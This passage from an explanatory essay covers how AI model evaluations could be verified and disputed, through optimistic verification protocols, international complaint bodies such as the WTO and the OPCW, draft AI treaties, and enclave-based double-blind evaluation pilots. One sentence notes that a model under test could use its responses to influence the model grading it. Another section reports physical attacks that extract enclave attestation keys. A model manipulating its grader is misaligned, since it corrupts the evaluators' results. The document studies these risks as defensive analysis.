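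Conway and colleagues avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places, or software that rounds identically on every machine. This may make the model slightly less accurate, so an evaluator would be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use. They also split each dispute into two phases. The parties first use halving to find the disputed operation, such as one matrix multiplication, while running the model at full speed on their own hardware. They then translate only this operation into simple instructions and use halving again to find the disputed instruction. With about 1,000 operations of a million instructions each, this takes 10 halvings and then 20, the same total as before. But the slow simulated processor that the contract can check has to run only one operation, and its 4 GB of memory never has to hold the whole model.

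*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary rounding but performs operations in a fixed order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum. The software lets the chip calculate many entries at once but makes it add the terms of each entry one after another. This is slower because it leaves some of the chip idle.

Verde can also settle disputes about training. The parties save the model's state at intervals, compare hashes to find the first interval on which they disagree, and rerun it with more frequent saves until they reach a single training step. With 20 saves at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training. They then compare hashes for each operation within that step. In many disputes the judge needn't calculate anything. The judge can detect a wrong operation from the agreed network design, and wrong starting weights from the hash tree. The judge runs the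 operation only if both parties agree on its inputs and disagree on its output.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts that honest results will differ and sets limits on how much. To set the limits, the researchers ran each model on several types of GPU, recorded the differences at every operation, and multiplied the largest differences by three. A challenger traces the disagreement through the network by looking for results outside the limits, until one operation remains.

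| System | How it handles rounding | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conway and colleagues | Arithmetic that is identical on all machines | LLaMA with 7 billion parameters | Runs in 32 GB of memory, for a 26 GB model |
| Arun and colleagues | Fixed order of operations | DistilBERT, and Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters | 58% to 218% more time to run a model, 67% to 374% more to train or fine-tune it |
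| Yao and colleagues | Limits on the permitted difference | ResNet-152, BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 0.3% more time for Qwen3-8B; a dispute costs the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times one run of the model |

For TAO, registering a result on an Ethereum test network used about 226,000 gas, and a dispute took 11 to 13 halvings of the disputed computation and about 2 million gas.

A cheat could exploit the small differences that the check permits. Yao and colleagues tested this by trying to change a model's answer through alterations to intermediate results that stayed within the limits. With measured limits, no attack succeeded on any of the three models they tried, and 1,000 honest runs of each model produced no false accusations. Limits derived from the theory of rounding gave much weaker protection. The version that holds in every case let attackers change BERT-large's answer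 in up to 58.6% of attempts. A tighter version, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93%, reduced this to zero for BERT-large but still let up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeed.

In TAO, a judge can check the theoretical limits from a single proof, but enforcing the measured limits requires a committee whose members rerun the operation and vote. TAO therefore catches crude cheating, such as a swapped model, without relying on a vote, but it needs an honest majority on the committee to catch the most careful cheating.

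Language models add a difficulty because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then be completely different. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on a rule for near-ties. The parties would find the earliest token on which they disagree and then search within the calculation that produced it. Their attacks on Qwen3-8B tested only the choice of the next token, so they provide little evidence about whole responses.

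These experiments are also small by the standards of current AI. None of the language models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the software that Arun and colleagues tested works only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers. The largest models run on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) takes another approach, which is to reproduce a GPU's own variation.

### Does anyone keep checking?

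An optimistic system is safe only if somebody checks the results. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers independently has a 50% chance of being dishonest, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. But if nobody ever cheats, checking costs money and finds nothing, so even honest checkers may stop, and cheating then becomes profitable. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

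Conway and colleagues model it as a game between a submitter, who posts a result, and a checker. Let $C$ be the cost of doing the computation, $R$ the reward for catching a false result and $L$ the checker's loss if a false result stands. The submitter gains $B$ from an undetected false result and loses a deposit $S$ if caught. In equilibrium, the submitter cheats with probability

$$p_c = \frac{C}{R + L}$$

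and the checker checks with probability

$$p_v = \frac{B + C}{B + S}.$$

Suppose $C$ is \$1, $R$ and $L$ are \$50 each, $B$ is \$9 and $S$ is \$91. The submitter then cheats 1% of the time and the checker looks at 10% of the results. A larger deposit reduces checking but not cheating, because $S$ appears only in the second formula. To reduce cheating, the designers have to make checking cheaper or more rewarding, or increase the checker's loss from false results.

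Their remedy is an "attention challenge", which forces checkers to show that they have done the work. The submitter first publishes only a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each checker hashes the result with its own address and must respond if the hash falls below a threshold. A checker who hasn't done the computation can't tell whether it has to respond, and pays a penalty if it should have and didn't. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of the computation. For a computation that costs \$0.001, a 0.1% chance and a penalty of slightly more than \$1 would be enough. But checkers could still save money by having one of them compute the result and share it with the others.

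Yao and colleagues instead combine voluntary challenges with random audits, which users pay for through their fees. If the audits cover 5% of results and catch nearly all the cheating in them, the penalty must be more than 20 times what a provider saves by cheating to deter it. A provider who saves \$8 by running a cheaper model must risk losing more than \$160.

Real systems already use this design. Optimism and Arbitrum process transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain, post the results, and let others challenge them. For AI, *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that an on-chain service run by ORA had processed millions of model runs without a successful attack, and gives the typical challenge period as seven days. This record does not show that the checking works, because it would be the same if nobody had tried to cheat or if false results had gone unnoticed. Telling these cases apart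 would require knowing how many results somebody independently reran and how many challenges followed.

An institute has better reasons to keep checking than a stranger on a blockchain. It handles few evaluations, and its reputation suffers if a false score stands. It could also occasionally post a false result, with the adjudicator's agreement, to test whether the other checkers notice.

### What the judge sees, and what the challenger needs

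How much the judge sees depends on the size of the disputed step. In opML, the judge receives one instruction and the few pieces of memory it uses. In Verde, the judge may receive all the inputs to an operation, which can be dozens of megabytes, although the parties can divide the operation further. In TAO, the committee members need the operation's inputs and any weights it uses.

These inputs can include weights, activations (the intermediate numbers that a network calculates from its input) or the input itself. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 17 million numbers, or 0.2% of a model with 8 billion parameters. Disclosing one matrix would do the developer little harm, but someone who could start disputes at will and choose a different matrix each time could expose the whole model in fewer than 500 disputes. The institute has more to lose from a single dispute, because if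 the disputed step is near the beginning of the network, the activations correspond almost directly to the words of the question, and anyone with the model's vocabulary table could read it.

To find an error, the challenger must rerun the model with the same weights and input, whereas the judge checks only the disputed step. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) raises a privacy concern about opML because the parties must reproduce the full record of a run, including users' prompts and activations. Yao and colleagues therefore limit their method to models with public weights, or to regulated settings where authorised verifiers can rerun the computation.

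In a double-blind evaluation, neither side could act as challenger, because each lacks the other's secret. They would need another party that both trusted with their secrets, and it would have to see all the material that the judge was meant to avoid seeing. The alternatives are evidence from enclaves or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. Producing such proofs is still slow. Arun and colleagues put the work at no less than 10,000 times that of the computation itself, and Yao and colleagues report proving times of tens of minutes for large language models.

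Halving is more useful for the marking, once a fair exchange has given both sides the responses and the answer key. If they disagree over whether the score is 37 or 52, the judge can settle it by seeing only a few bytes of either file.

A correct computation may still use the wrong model. The judge can establish that the responses came from the weights the developer committed to beforehand, but not that customers use the same weights. Checking only the quality of the answers would be worse. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* points out that a provider could pass such a test with a smaller, cheaper model, as long as its answers were good enough. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer would have a motive to substitute a weaker model.

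Halving also cannot establish whether somebody withheld a result. It starts from two conflicting claims, and a developer who runs the test and announces nothing has made no claim to challenge. A deadline can make the silent party lose by default, but the judge cannot tell whether the developer refused to send the responses, the network lost them, or the institute is pretending not to have received them. Settling such a complaint still requires an arbiter that can supply the missing item or cancel the exchange for both sides.

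## 1949 to 2025: international bodies that act on complaint

The arbiter of 1998 can supply a missing item because the complainant already holds an encrypted copy. An international court has no such copy, so if a state withholds a document, the judges can ask for it and, if the state still refuses, must decide what to infer from the refusal. The cryptographic proofs also assume that the arbiter is honest, that both parties can reach it, and that a cheated party will complain, and all three assumptions have caused problems for states.

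### When a party keeps the evidence to itself

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The United Kingdom took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which gave its main judgment in April 1949. Albania argued that the ships' passage was not innocent. Their orders were relevant to this question, so the court asked for XCU, the naval document that contained them. The British government refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about the document.

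The court's statute requires it to take formal note of such a refusal but specifies no consequence. The judges said they could not know what the orders contained, and that the refusal gave them no reason to change the conclusions they drew from the events. They found that the passage had been lawful, so withholding the orders did not harm the British case on this point.

The judges were more willing to draw conclusions about Albania. Nobody had proved who laid the mines, and Albania's control of the coast made it hard for the British to collect direct proof there. The court therefore let the British rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. Naval experts visited the area and reported that lookouts on the shore would have noticed ships laying mines. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.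 In December 1949 they set the compensation at £843,947. Albania denied that the court had the power to fix a sum, and more than 40 years passed before it settled.

The court was honest, as far as anyone has shown, and both states could reach it. But it could not obtain the missing document, and its ruling did not get the money paid.

A trade dispute 50 years later is closer to a model evaluation, because the withheld material was commercial. Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. To prove part of its case, Brazil needed the terms on which Canada's export credit agency had financed a sale to an American airline. The WTO panel, a small group of experts that hears a dispute first, asked Canada for these terms. The panel had drawn up rules to protect business secrets, but Canada didn't think they were strict enough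 and withheld the details. The panel then found too little evidence of a subsidy in that sale.

Brazil appealed, arguing that the panel should have drawn an adverse inference, which means concluding from a refusal that the missing evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, ruled in August 1999 that countries must answer a panel's questions and that a panel may draw such an inference if they refuse. It described the inference as a conclusion from the facts, not a punishment. The appeal judges said they might well have drawn it themselves, but they left the choice to the panel, so Brazil lost the point. Brazil had to bring another case in 2001 to win part of what it wanted.

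Judges can choose whether to draw an adverse inference, so a party can withhold evidence and gamble that they won't. The arbiter of 1998 has no such discretion, since its records determine its answer to every complaint. A developer and an institute could remove some of the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand what a refusal will mean. For example, they could agree that if the developer doesn't deliver the model's responses by a certain date, the adjudicator will record that the model has not passed, though such a deadline would bring back the problem with time-outs.

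Canada's behaviour also shows that an arbiter's honesty is of little use if the parties don't believe in it. Canada withheld the evidence because it doubted that the safeguards were good enough, and it didn't need proof that the panel would leak the loan terms.

### A court without judges

The Appellate Body later became unable to hear appeals. It is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The countries of the WTO appoint them by consensus, so a single country can block an appointment. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. After 10 December 2019 only one member was left, and her term ended in November 2020. The seats were still empty at the end of 2025.

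Disputes could still go to a panel, but the losing side could now block the ruling by appealing. A panel's ruling takes effect when the WTO's members adopt it, which they do almost automatically within 60 days unless one side appeals. Adoption then has to wait until the appeal is over, and because nobody is able to hear the appeal, the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". Indonesia did it in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the European Union and against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

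In the terms of the 1998 protocol, the loser of a WTO dispute has an abort request that works even when the arbiter is missing, and the winner has no resolve request to counter it. The protocol's security proof assumes that every complaint eventually arrives. At the WTO, one country could delay the answer indefinitely by vetoing appointments, without bribing a judge or blocking a message.

In 2020 the European Union, China and several other members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. This helps only members that have joined, and neither the United States nor Indonesia had done so by the end of 2025. The WTO could have limited the damage by letting a panel's ruling stand by default unless the appeal judges overturned it by a set date. A mistaken ruling would then survive whenever the appeal court was out of action, but the losing side would have no reason to disable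 the court. Anyone designing an adjudicator for AI evaluations also has to choose what happens if it never responds.

### A right of inspection that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, favours the complainant by default. According to *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory to clear up a suspected violation, and the other member must allow it. The request goes to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead, even if the Council is deadlocked, unless three-quarters of all Council members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.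 The accuser and the accused cannot take part in this decision.

An annex to the treaty, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, specifies what the complaint must contain. The accuser must describe the site, name the provisions it thinks the other side has broken, and supply the information behind its suspicion. This is much more than the 1998 arbiter needs, and it may force the accuser to reveal how its spies or satellites got that information.

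The inspection then runs to a timetable:

1. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land. None of them may be a national of either state.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the accused state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. If the accused state objects to the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site, it has 24 hours to propose a wider one. It must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 36 hours.
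4. The two sides can argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing.
5. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to extend it.

Inside, the inspectors negotiate what they may see, under a procedure called "managed access". The accused state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for certain listed substances. It can also let the inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of showing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. The final report describes how far the state cooperated, so a refusal goes on record, much as it did at the Corfu Channel hearings.

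The restriction on chemical analysis would suit a model evaluation well. The inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present and need not learn what else the factory makes, just as a secure computation can give an institute a score without revealing the responses. The rest of the procedure is poorly suited to a data centre. The 12 hours' notice and 108 hours' delay would give a developer five days to delete or replace any file. The inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site but not people, who could carry a model's weights out on a drive. Traces of a nerve agent may also linger in soil or waste water that the inspectors can sample from outside the boundary, but a deleted file leaves nothing to find there. A developer and an institute would therefore have to create their evidence before any dispute begins, by signing and committing to their files.

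In July 2025 the OPCW's Director-General reported that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested an investigation of alleged use, which is the treaty's other formal procedure. Yet over the previous decade the OPCW had carried out improvised missions concerning the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. The lack of formal requests is therefore not a good sign, as it would be in an optimistic protocol, where an idle arbiter suggests that the parties are completing their exchanges without disputes.

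In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, a coalition led by the United States responded to a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma with air strikes a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. In the cryptographic model, a cheated party can only complain or accept the loss, but a powerful state can also act on its own.

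The states' preferred route is much milder, as a 2026 complaint shows. In February, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from epibatidine, a poison found in dart frogs. Russia called this absurd and, as the Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'* reports, argued that the OPCW could not consider the matter because epibatidine falls outside the Convention. The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill or harm through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. On 5 March the five states asked the Executive Council to obtain a clarification from Russia, which then had ten days to respond. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) is dated 13 March, so Russia met the deadline.

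The deadline produced a reply, but the reply did not satisfy the accusers. On 4 May, the sixtieth day after the request, France wrote to the OPCW again, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) records. After 60 days without a resolution, a state can ask for a special session of all the treaty's members. At the members' next annual conference, the British delegation still described Russia as the gravest threat to the treaty and accused it of using riot control agents in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step.

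Part of the explanation may be that a challenge inspection is risky for the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing after five days' delay, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, and the Council can consider making the accuser pay if it abused the procedure. By contrast, WTO members have filed more than 600 complaints since 1995. A trade complaint is routine, and a country that wins one can expect some economic benefit. In AI evaluations, a dispute over a missing score might be similarly routine, while accusing a rival of faking a safety test would be more like accusing a state of hiding nerve gas.

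The OPCW might also struggle to arrive on time if it received a request. Its members are supposed to give inspectors visas, entry points, flight clearances and radio frequencies in advance. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named an entry point and 107 had supplied nothing about radio frequencies. Twenty had either not replied about visas or given incomplete information. Inspectors can usually serve for no more than seven years, so the organisation loses experience. An arbiter that goes unused for decades has to keep practising for a case that may never come, and its members have little reason to keep their arrangements up to date.

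### Who carries out challenge inspections

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a dataset of 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015. It records who checks compliance, for what purpose and how much access the inspectors get. In April 2026 the centre gave the data to about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals for a two-day research event. *Who Watches?*, one of the resulting analyses, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, compared types of inspector across bilateral and multilateral agreements.

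The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 two-party arrangements, but in only 53% of those with more members. Another 26% of these multi-party arrangements relied on a body created by the treaty, and 21% on an existing outside organisation. These two types of institution carried out 21% of all the arrangements in the dataset but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. If each challenge verification counts as one arrangement, they made up about 43% of the institutional arrangements, compared with 5% of those in which the parties inspected each other.

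Chennery and colleagues take this to mean that an institution's credibility matters when relations are hostile. That may well be right, but the numbers are small, and they could also arise because two states that already inspect each other regularly may have less need of a special procedure for suspicions. The dataset also counts arrangements, not how often they were used. For example, the chemical weapons treaty's procedure for challenge inspections is institutional, but it has still never been used.

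Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers at the centre, write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. They offer this as a historical observation and do not derive it from the dataset. For an AI treaty, they propose inspections that nobody would need to request by making an accusation. Sensors and records would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly would automatically start an inspection.

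This would solve the problem of the unwilling complainant, but it would require constant monitoring, which an offline arbiter was meant to avoid. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material this way, with cameras and seals at declared sites and about 3,000 verification activities a year. Unusual electricity use might reveal an undeclared training run, but not that a developer had sent an institute false responses. The nearest equivalent for evaluations would be a trigger based on paperwork, such as neither side registering an expected result by the agreed date.

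A state also has to notice a violation before it can complain. Many arms control treaties rely on states' own satellites and other sensors for this, and some forbid the parties to interfere with them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in the dataset, all in two-party treaties. But the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is open to all countries, has similar wording, so the coding may have missed some. Satellites cannot show whether someone marked a test correctly, so an institute would depend on the records it received during the evaluation.

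### Complaints in draft treaties on AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows heavily from the chemical weapons treaty. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research and place large groups of AI chips under continuous monitoring. A country that suspects another of breaking the agreement notifies that country, the Director-General and an Executive Council. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If this doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to adjudicate and can request a challenge inspection.

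Scher and colleagues halved the chemical weapons treaty's ten-day period because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They also changed who can start an inspection, which is more important.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clarify | 10 days | 5 days, after an acknowledgement within 36 hours |
| What starts an inspection | One state's request | Consensus of the Executive Council |
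| What stops it | Three-quarters of the Council within 12 hours, excluding the two states involved | One Council member's objection |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Checks on those leaving | Vehicles, but not people | People and vehicles |
| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General, with no nationals of either state | Inspectors whom both states have approved |

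The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The draft's article on inspections does not exclude a member from decisions about itself, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. These are also the two states most likely to be in dispute, and when they accuse each other, there is no third party to settle a problem that two distrustful parties cannot solve alone. The model of an honest arbiter therefore fails even if every official is honest. Adding members would bring in other views, but under a consensus rule each new member would also have a veto.

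The drafters chose this because they expect the agreement to work only if both powers lead it, and neither is likely to accept being outvoted on inspections of its own sites. They also don't rely on the Council alone. The United States and China would each run their own checks, officials would monitor declared chip clusters continuously, and whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 per country per year, which suggests that the drafters worry more about overuse than about the disuse seen with the chemical weapons procedure.

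If the Council doesn't act, a country with credible evidence of a dangerous project may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes and which the Council reviews afterwards. The drafters hope that the short deadlines will persuade countries to wait for a ruling before they resort to force. But the draft's article on disputes gives the accused a deadline to reply without giving the Council a deadline to decide. A complainant could receive its clarification on the fifth day and then wait indefinitely for a ruling. The timeliness property in the protocols of 1998 and 1999 is meant to prevent this kind of indefinite wait.

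The agreement's technical body also could not keep evaluation materials confidential, because it would have to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That rule makes sense for reassuring two suspicious powers about hidden computing projects. But it would make the body unsuitable as an arbiter for double-blind evaluations, since a Chinese developer's responses or an American institute's marking key would go to the rival government.

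A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses an online third party for evaluations. Its Article XIII lets an international agency require tests of AI models, which the agency's own officials would run at its facilities or at monitored computing sites. Governments may learn which tests took place and may receive a summary of the results, but would not get access to models they had not trained. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes almost the same article, but gives the agency's role to its own technical body.

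Under this arrangement, tests take place without anyone having to complain, so a government that is afraid to accuse a powerful neighbour still benefits. However, the officials would handle every model they tested and know all the questions, which makes the agency as attractive to spies as any online arbiter. The results are meant to show whether the limits on training and research need to change, rather than to settle a dispute. The article gives a developer no procedure of its own for challenging a score it believes is wrong. Its government could raise the matter under the general complaints procedure, where the Executive Council would make the final decision.

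## 2024 to 2026: confidential AI evaluations and what is disputed about evaluations

An enclave could replace the officials who run the tests in these draft treaties, if both sides trust its hardware and software. Two pilots have tested models inside enclaves, one in 2024 with stand-ins for the secret files and one in 2026 with real ones.

### The two pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the 2024 pilot with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest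 of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it.

None of these files was secret, so the pilot could not show whether a company would trust an enclave with something valuable. Google DeepMind did so in the second pilot, announced on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

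Two organisations tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used reserved questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. The enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one Nvidia H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues reported a loss of speed of less than 5%.

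An evaluation of this kind has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and its own code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its secret files for the other to practise on.
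5. Each uploads its real files and code, with the secret parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and tells the enclave that it approves.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they have agreed.

A party whose code contains trade secrets may hide some lines from the reviewer if a checking tool confirms that they call only functions from an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The reviewer doesn't learn how the hidden lines combine these operations, but knows that the lines cannot copy the reviewer's files elsewhere.

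The signed hash is similarly useless to anyone who doesn't know which program it belongs to. The remedy is to publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can then compile it and compare hashes, and a single honest person who gets a mismatch can expose a substitution. The lowest layers of the chip's own software remain closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

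### Where the pilot relied on trust

Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot did not fully meet this design. Gemini runs partly on unpublished Google code, and replacing it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect everything that would handle its questions. Outsiders cannot compile an exact copy of the enclave's operating system, because private signing keys go into each build. Finally, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

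An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against its users. In this case the cloud provider was Google, the developer's parent company, which had a stake in the result, ran the machine and vouched for the enclave. AVERI could reasonably accept this in a friendly trial, but a government testing a rival's model would want someone else to host the machine and would want to check the attestation itself.

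The attestation also did not cover the marking. AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff judged them. Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the responses, so it could not have checked the marking if it had thought it too harsh. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot offers no example of how the two sides would handle a disagreement. They also give the version of the AILuminate standard as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, and resolving a dispute would require establishing which one the markers had used.

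If software does the marking, an enclave can record it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes this for agencies that use a language model to help score funding applications. For each application, the enclave signs a record containing:

- a hash of the original document;
- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read;
- measurements that identify the model and the marking rules;
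- the time and the output.

An appeal board can then check that the agency used the model and rules it had declared, without seeing either. Bicakci says that such a record does not show that the judgement was good. The cleaning removes hidden instructions, such as a request for full marks in white text on a white page. An AI evaluation would need the same precaution, because a model under test could use its responses to try to influence the model marking them.

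The party that launches the enclave can also switch it off. If both sides are supposed to receive the score, a developer that hosts the enclave could read its own copy before deciding whether to release the institute's. The enclave could instead send the institute's copy first and wait for a signed receipt before releasing the developer's, but then the institute could take the score and never send the receipt. Sending the score only to the institute avoids this problem, but a developer whose own tests suggest a bad result could still switch off the enclave before the evaluation finishes.

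### Why each side needs an enclave and a clock

*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) proved that two parties cannot compute every function fairly if only one of them has an enclave, even if that enclave contains a clock that its owner cannot tamper with. If both parties have enclaves with such clocks, they can compute any function fairly under a slightly weaker definition of fairness.

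The method starts with each party giving its input to its own enclave. The enclaves establish a shared secret key, exchange the encrypted inputs and compute the result, but neither releases it to its owner yet. Each is programmed to release the result after a very long wait, such as $2^{40}$ seconds (about 35,000 years). The enclaves then take turns sending acknowledgements, and each enclave halves its remaining wait whenever it receives one, so after 40 halvings the wait is one second.

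Suppose the developer cuts the connection when its enclave is due to release the score in $2^{20}$ seconds (about 12 days). The institute's enclave is at most one halving behind, so the institute gets the score within about 24 days. In general, if a cheating party gets the result after $n$ rounds, the honest party gets it within $2n$ rounds.

Unlike gradual release, this method does not favour the side with the faster computers, because both sides must wait for a clock. A twofold difference in waiting time can still matter. If the developer planned to launch its model in two weeks, it would know the score before the launch, but the institute would not. The institute's enclave must also keep running for all 24 days, because the key to its memory is lost when it stops.

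The proof that one enclave is not enough uses the example of two parties exchanging signatures on a contract. A party without an enclave can run its side of the protocol as fast as its computer allows, so the protocol can't force it to wait. Suppose this party stops just before sending the last message. If it could ever work out the other party's signature from what it already holds, it can do so immediately by pretending that the waiting time has passed. Fairness then requires that the other party also get the signature it is owed within a reasonable time, without the last message, so that message was unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes the messages one by one until the parties are exchanging signatures without communicating, which is impossible.

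When both parties have enclaves with clocks, a party that stops early may have to wait too, and each message removed can double the wait. After 40 removals, a one-second wait can grow to about 35,000 years. The argument then no longer produces a contradiction, because nobody expects a result in a useful time.

One enclave with a clock is still enough for a fair coin toss, which two parties cannot achieve with ordinary computers. The enclave tosses the coin and sends the result to the other party one round before showing it to its owner. If the message doesn't arrive in time, the other party tosses its own coin. The owner can block the message, but it hasn't seen the result yet, so blocking can't favour heads or tails. A developer and an institute could use such tosses to pick questions from a large stock, so that neither could steer the selection.

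Attestations also bring back a problem that private contract signatures were designed to solve. An attestation convinces anyone who sees it, so a dishonest party can use one to prove to an outsider that the other side took part. Pass and colleagues show that an attestation no longer proves this if it does not identify the chip and both parties have enclaves, because the dishonest party could have produced it on its own machine. But an adjudicator may need to know whose machine ran the test. A developer and an institute that want their attestations to count as evidence would have to give up some of this protection.

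### Attestations after the attacks of 2025

All of this assumes that nobody can break into the enclave. In 2025 several research groups published attacks that require physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes one of them, TEE.fail, as cheap, fairly simple and effective against the latest protections from all three major chip makers. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to defeat the protections on Nvidia's GPUs too.

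Intel acknowledged that two earlier attacks could expose attestation keys. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about the newer attack, Intel repeated its position that its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. That may be a sensible limit for a product aimed at cloud customers, who mostly worry about software intruders and curious employees, but it is a serious one for a test in which the host may want to cheat, because the host has physical access to the machine.

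With a stolen key, a host could sign a report falsely stating that the approved software had run in a genuine enclave. It could then read the institute's questions and substitute a safer model, and the institute's checks would still succeed. A valid attestation is therefore good evidence only if the host had no opportunity to extract the key. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to cheat, but these attacks may allow a provider with enough access to its own machines to cheat without that help.

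The attacks also undermine a fallback that Pass and colleagues studied, the "transparent enclave", which leaks everything inside it except the signing key. Two parties who both have such enclaves can still make commitments, because the signatures remain trustworthy. If an attack extracts the signing key, the signatures can no longer be trusted either.

Attestations are also harder to rely on when a complaint comes months after the test. The evaluator sends a random number that the enclave includes in the signed report, which convinces the evaluator at the time that the attestation is fresh. But an adjudicator who sees the report later cannot tell whether somebody forged it with a key stolen after the test. Both parties could guard against this by signing a hash of the attestation on the day of the test and storing the signed hash somewhere neither controls.

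A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A state can send its agents into any building on its territory. Governments that wanted to rely on attestations would have to control physical access to the machine, for example by keeping it in a room sealed by inspectors from both sides.

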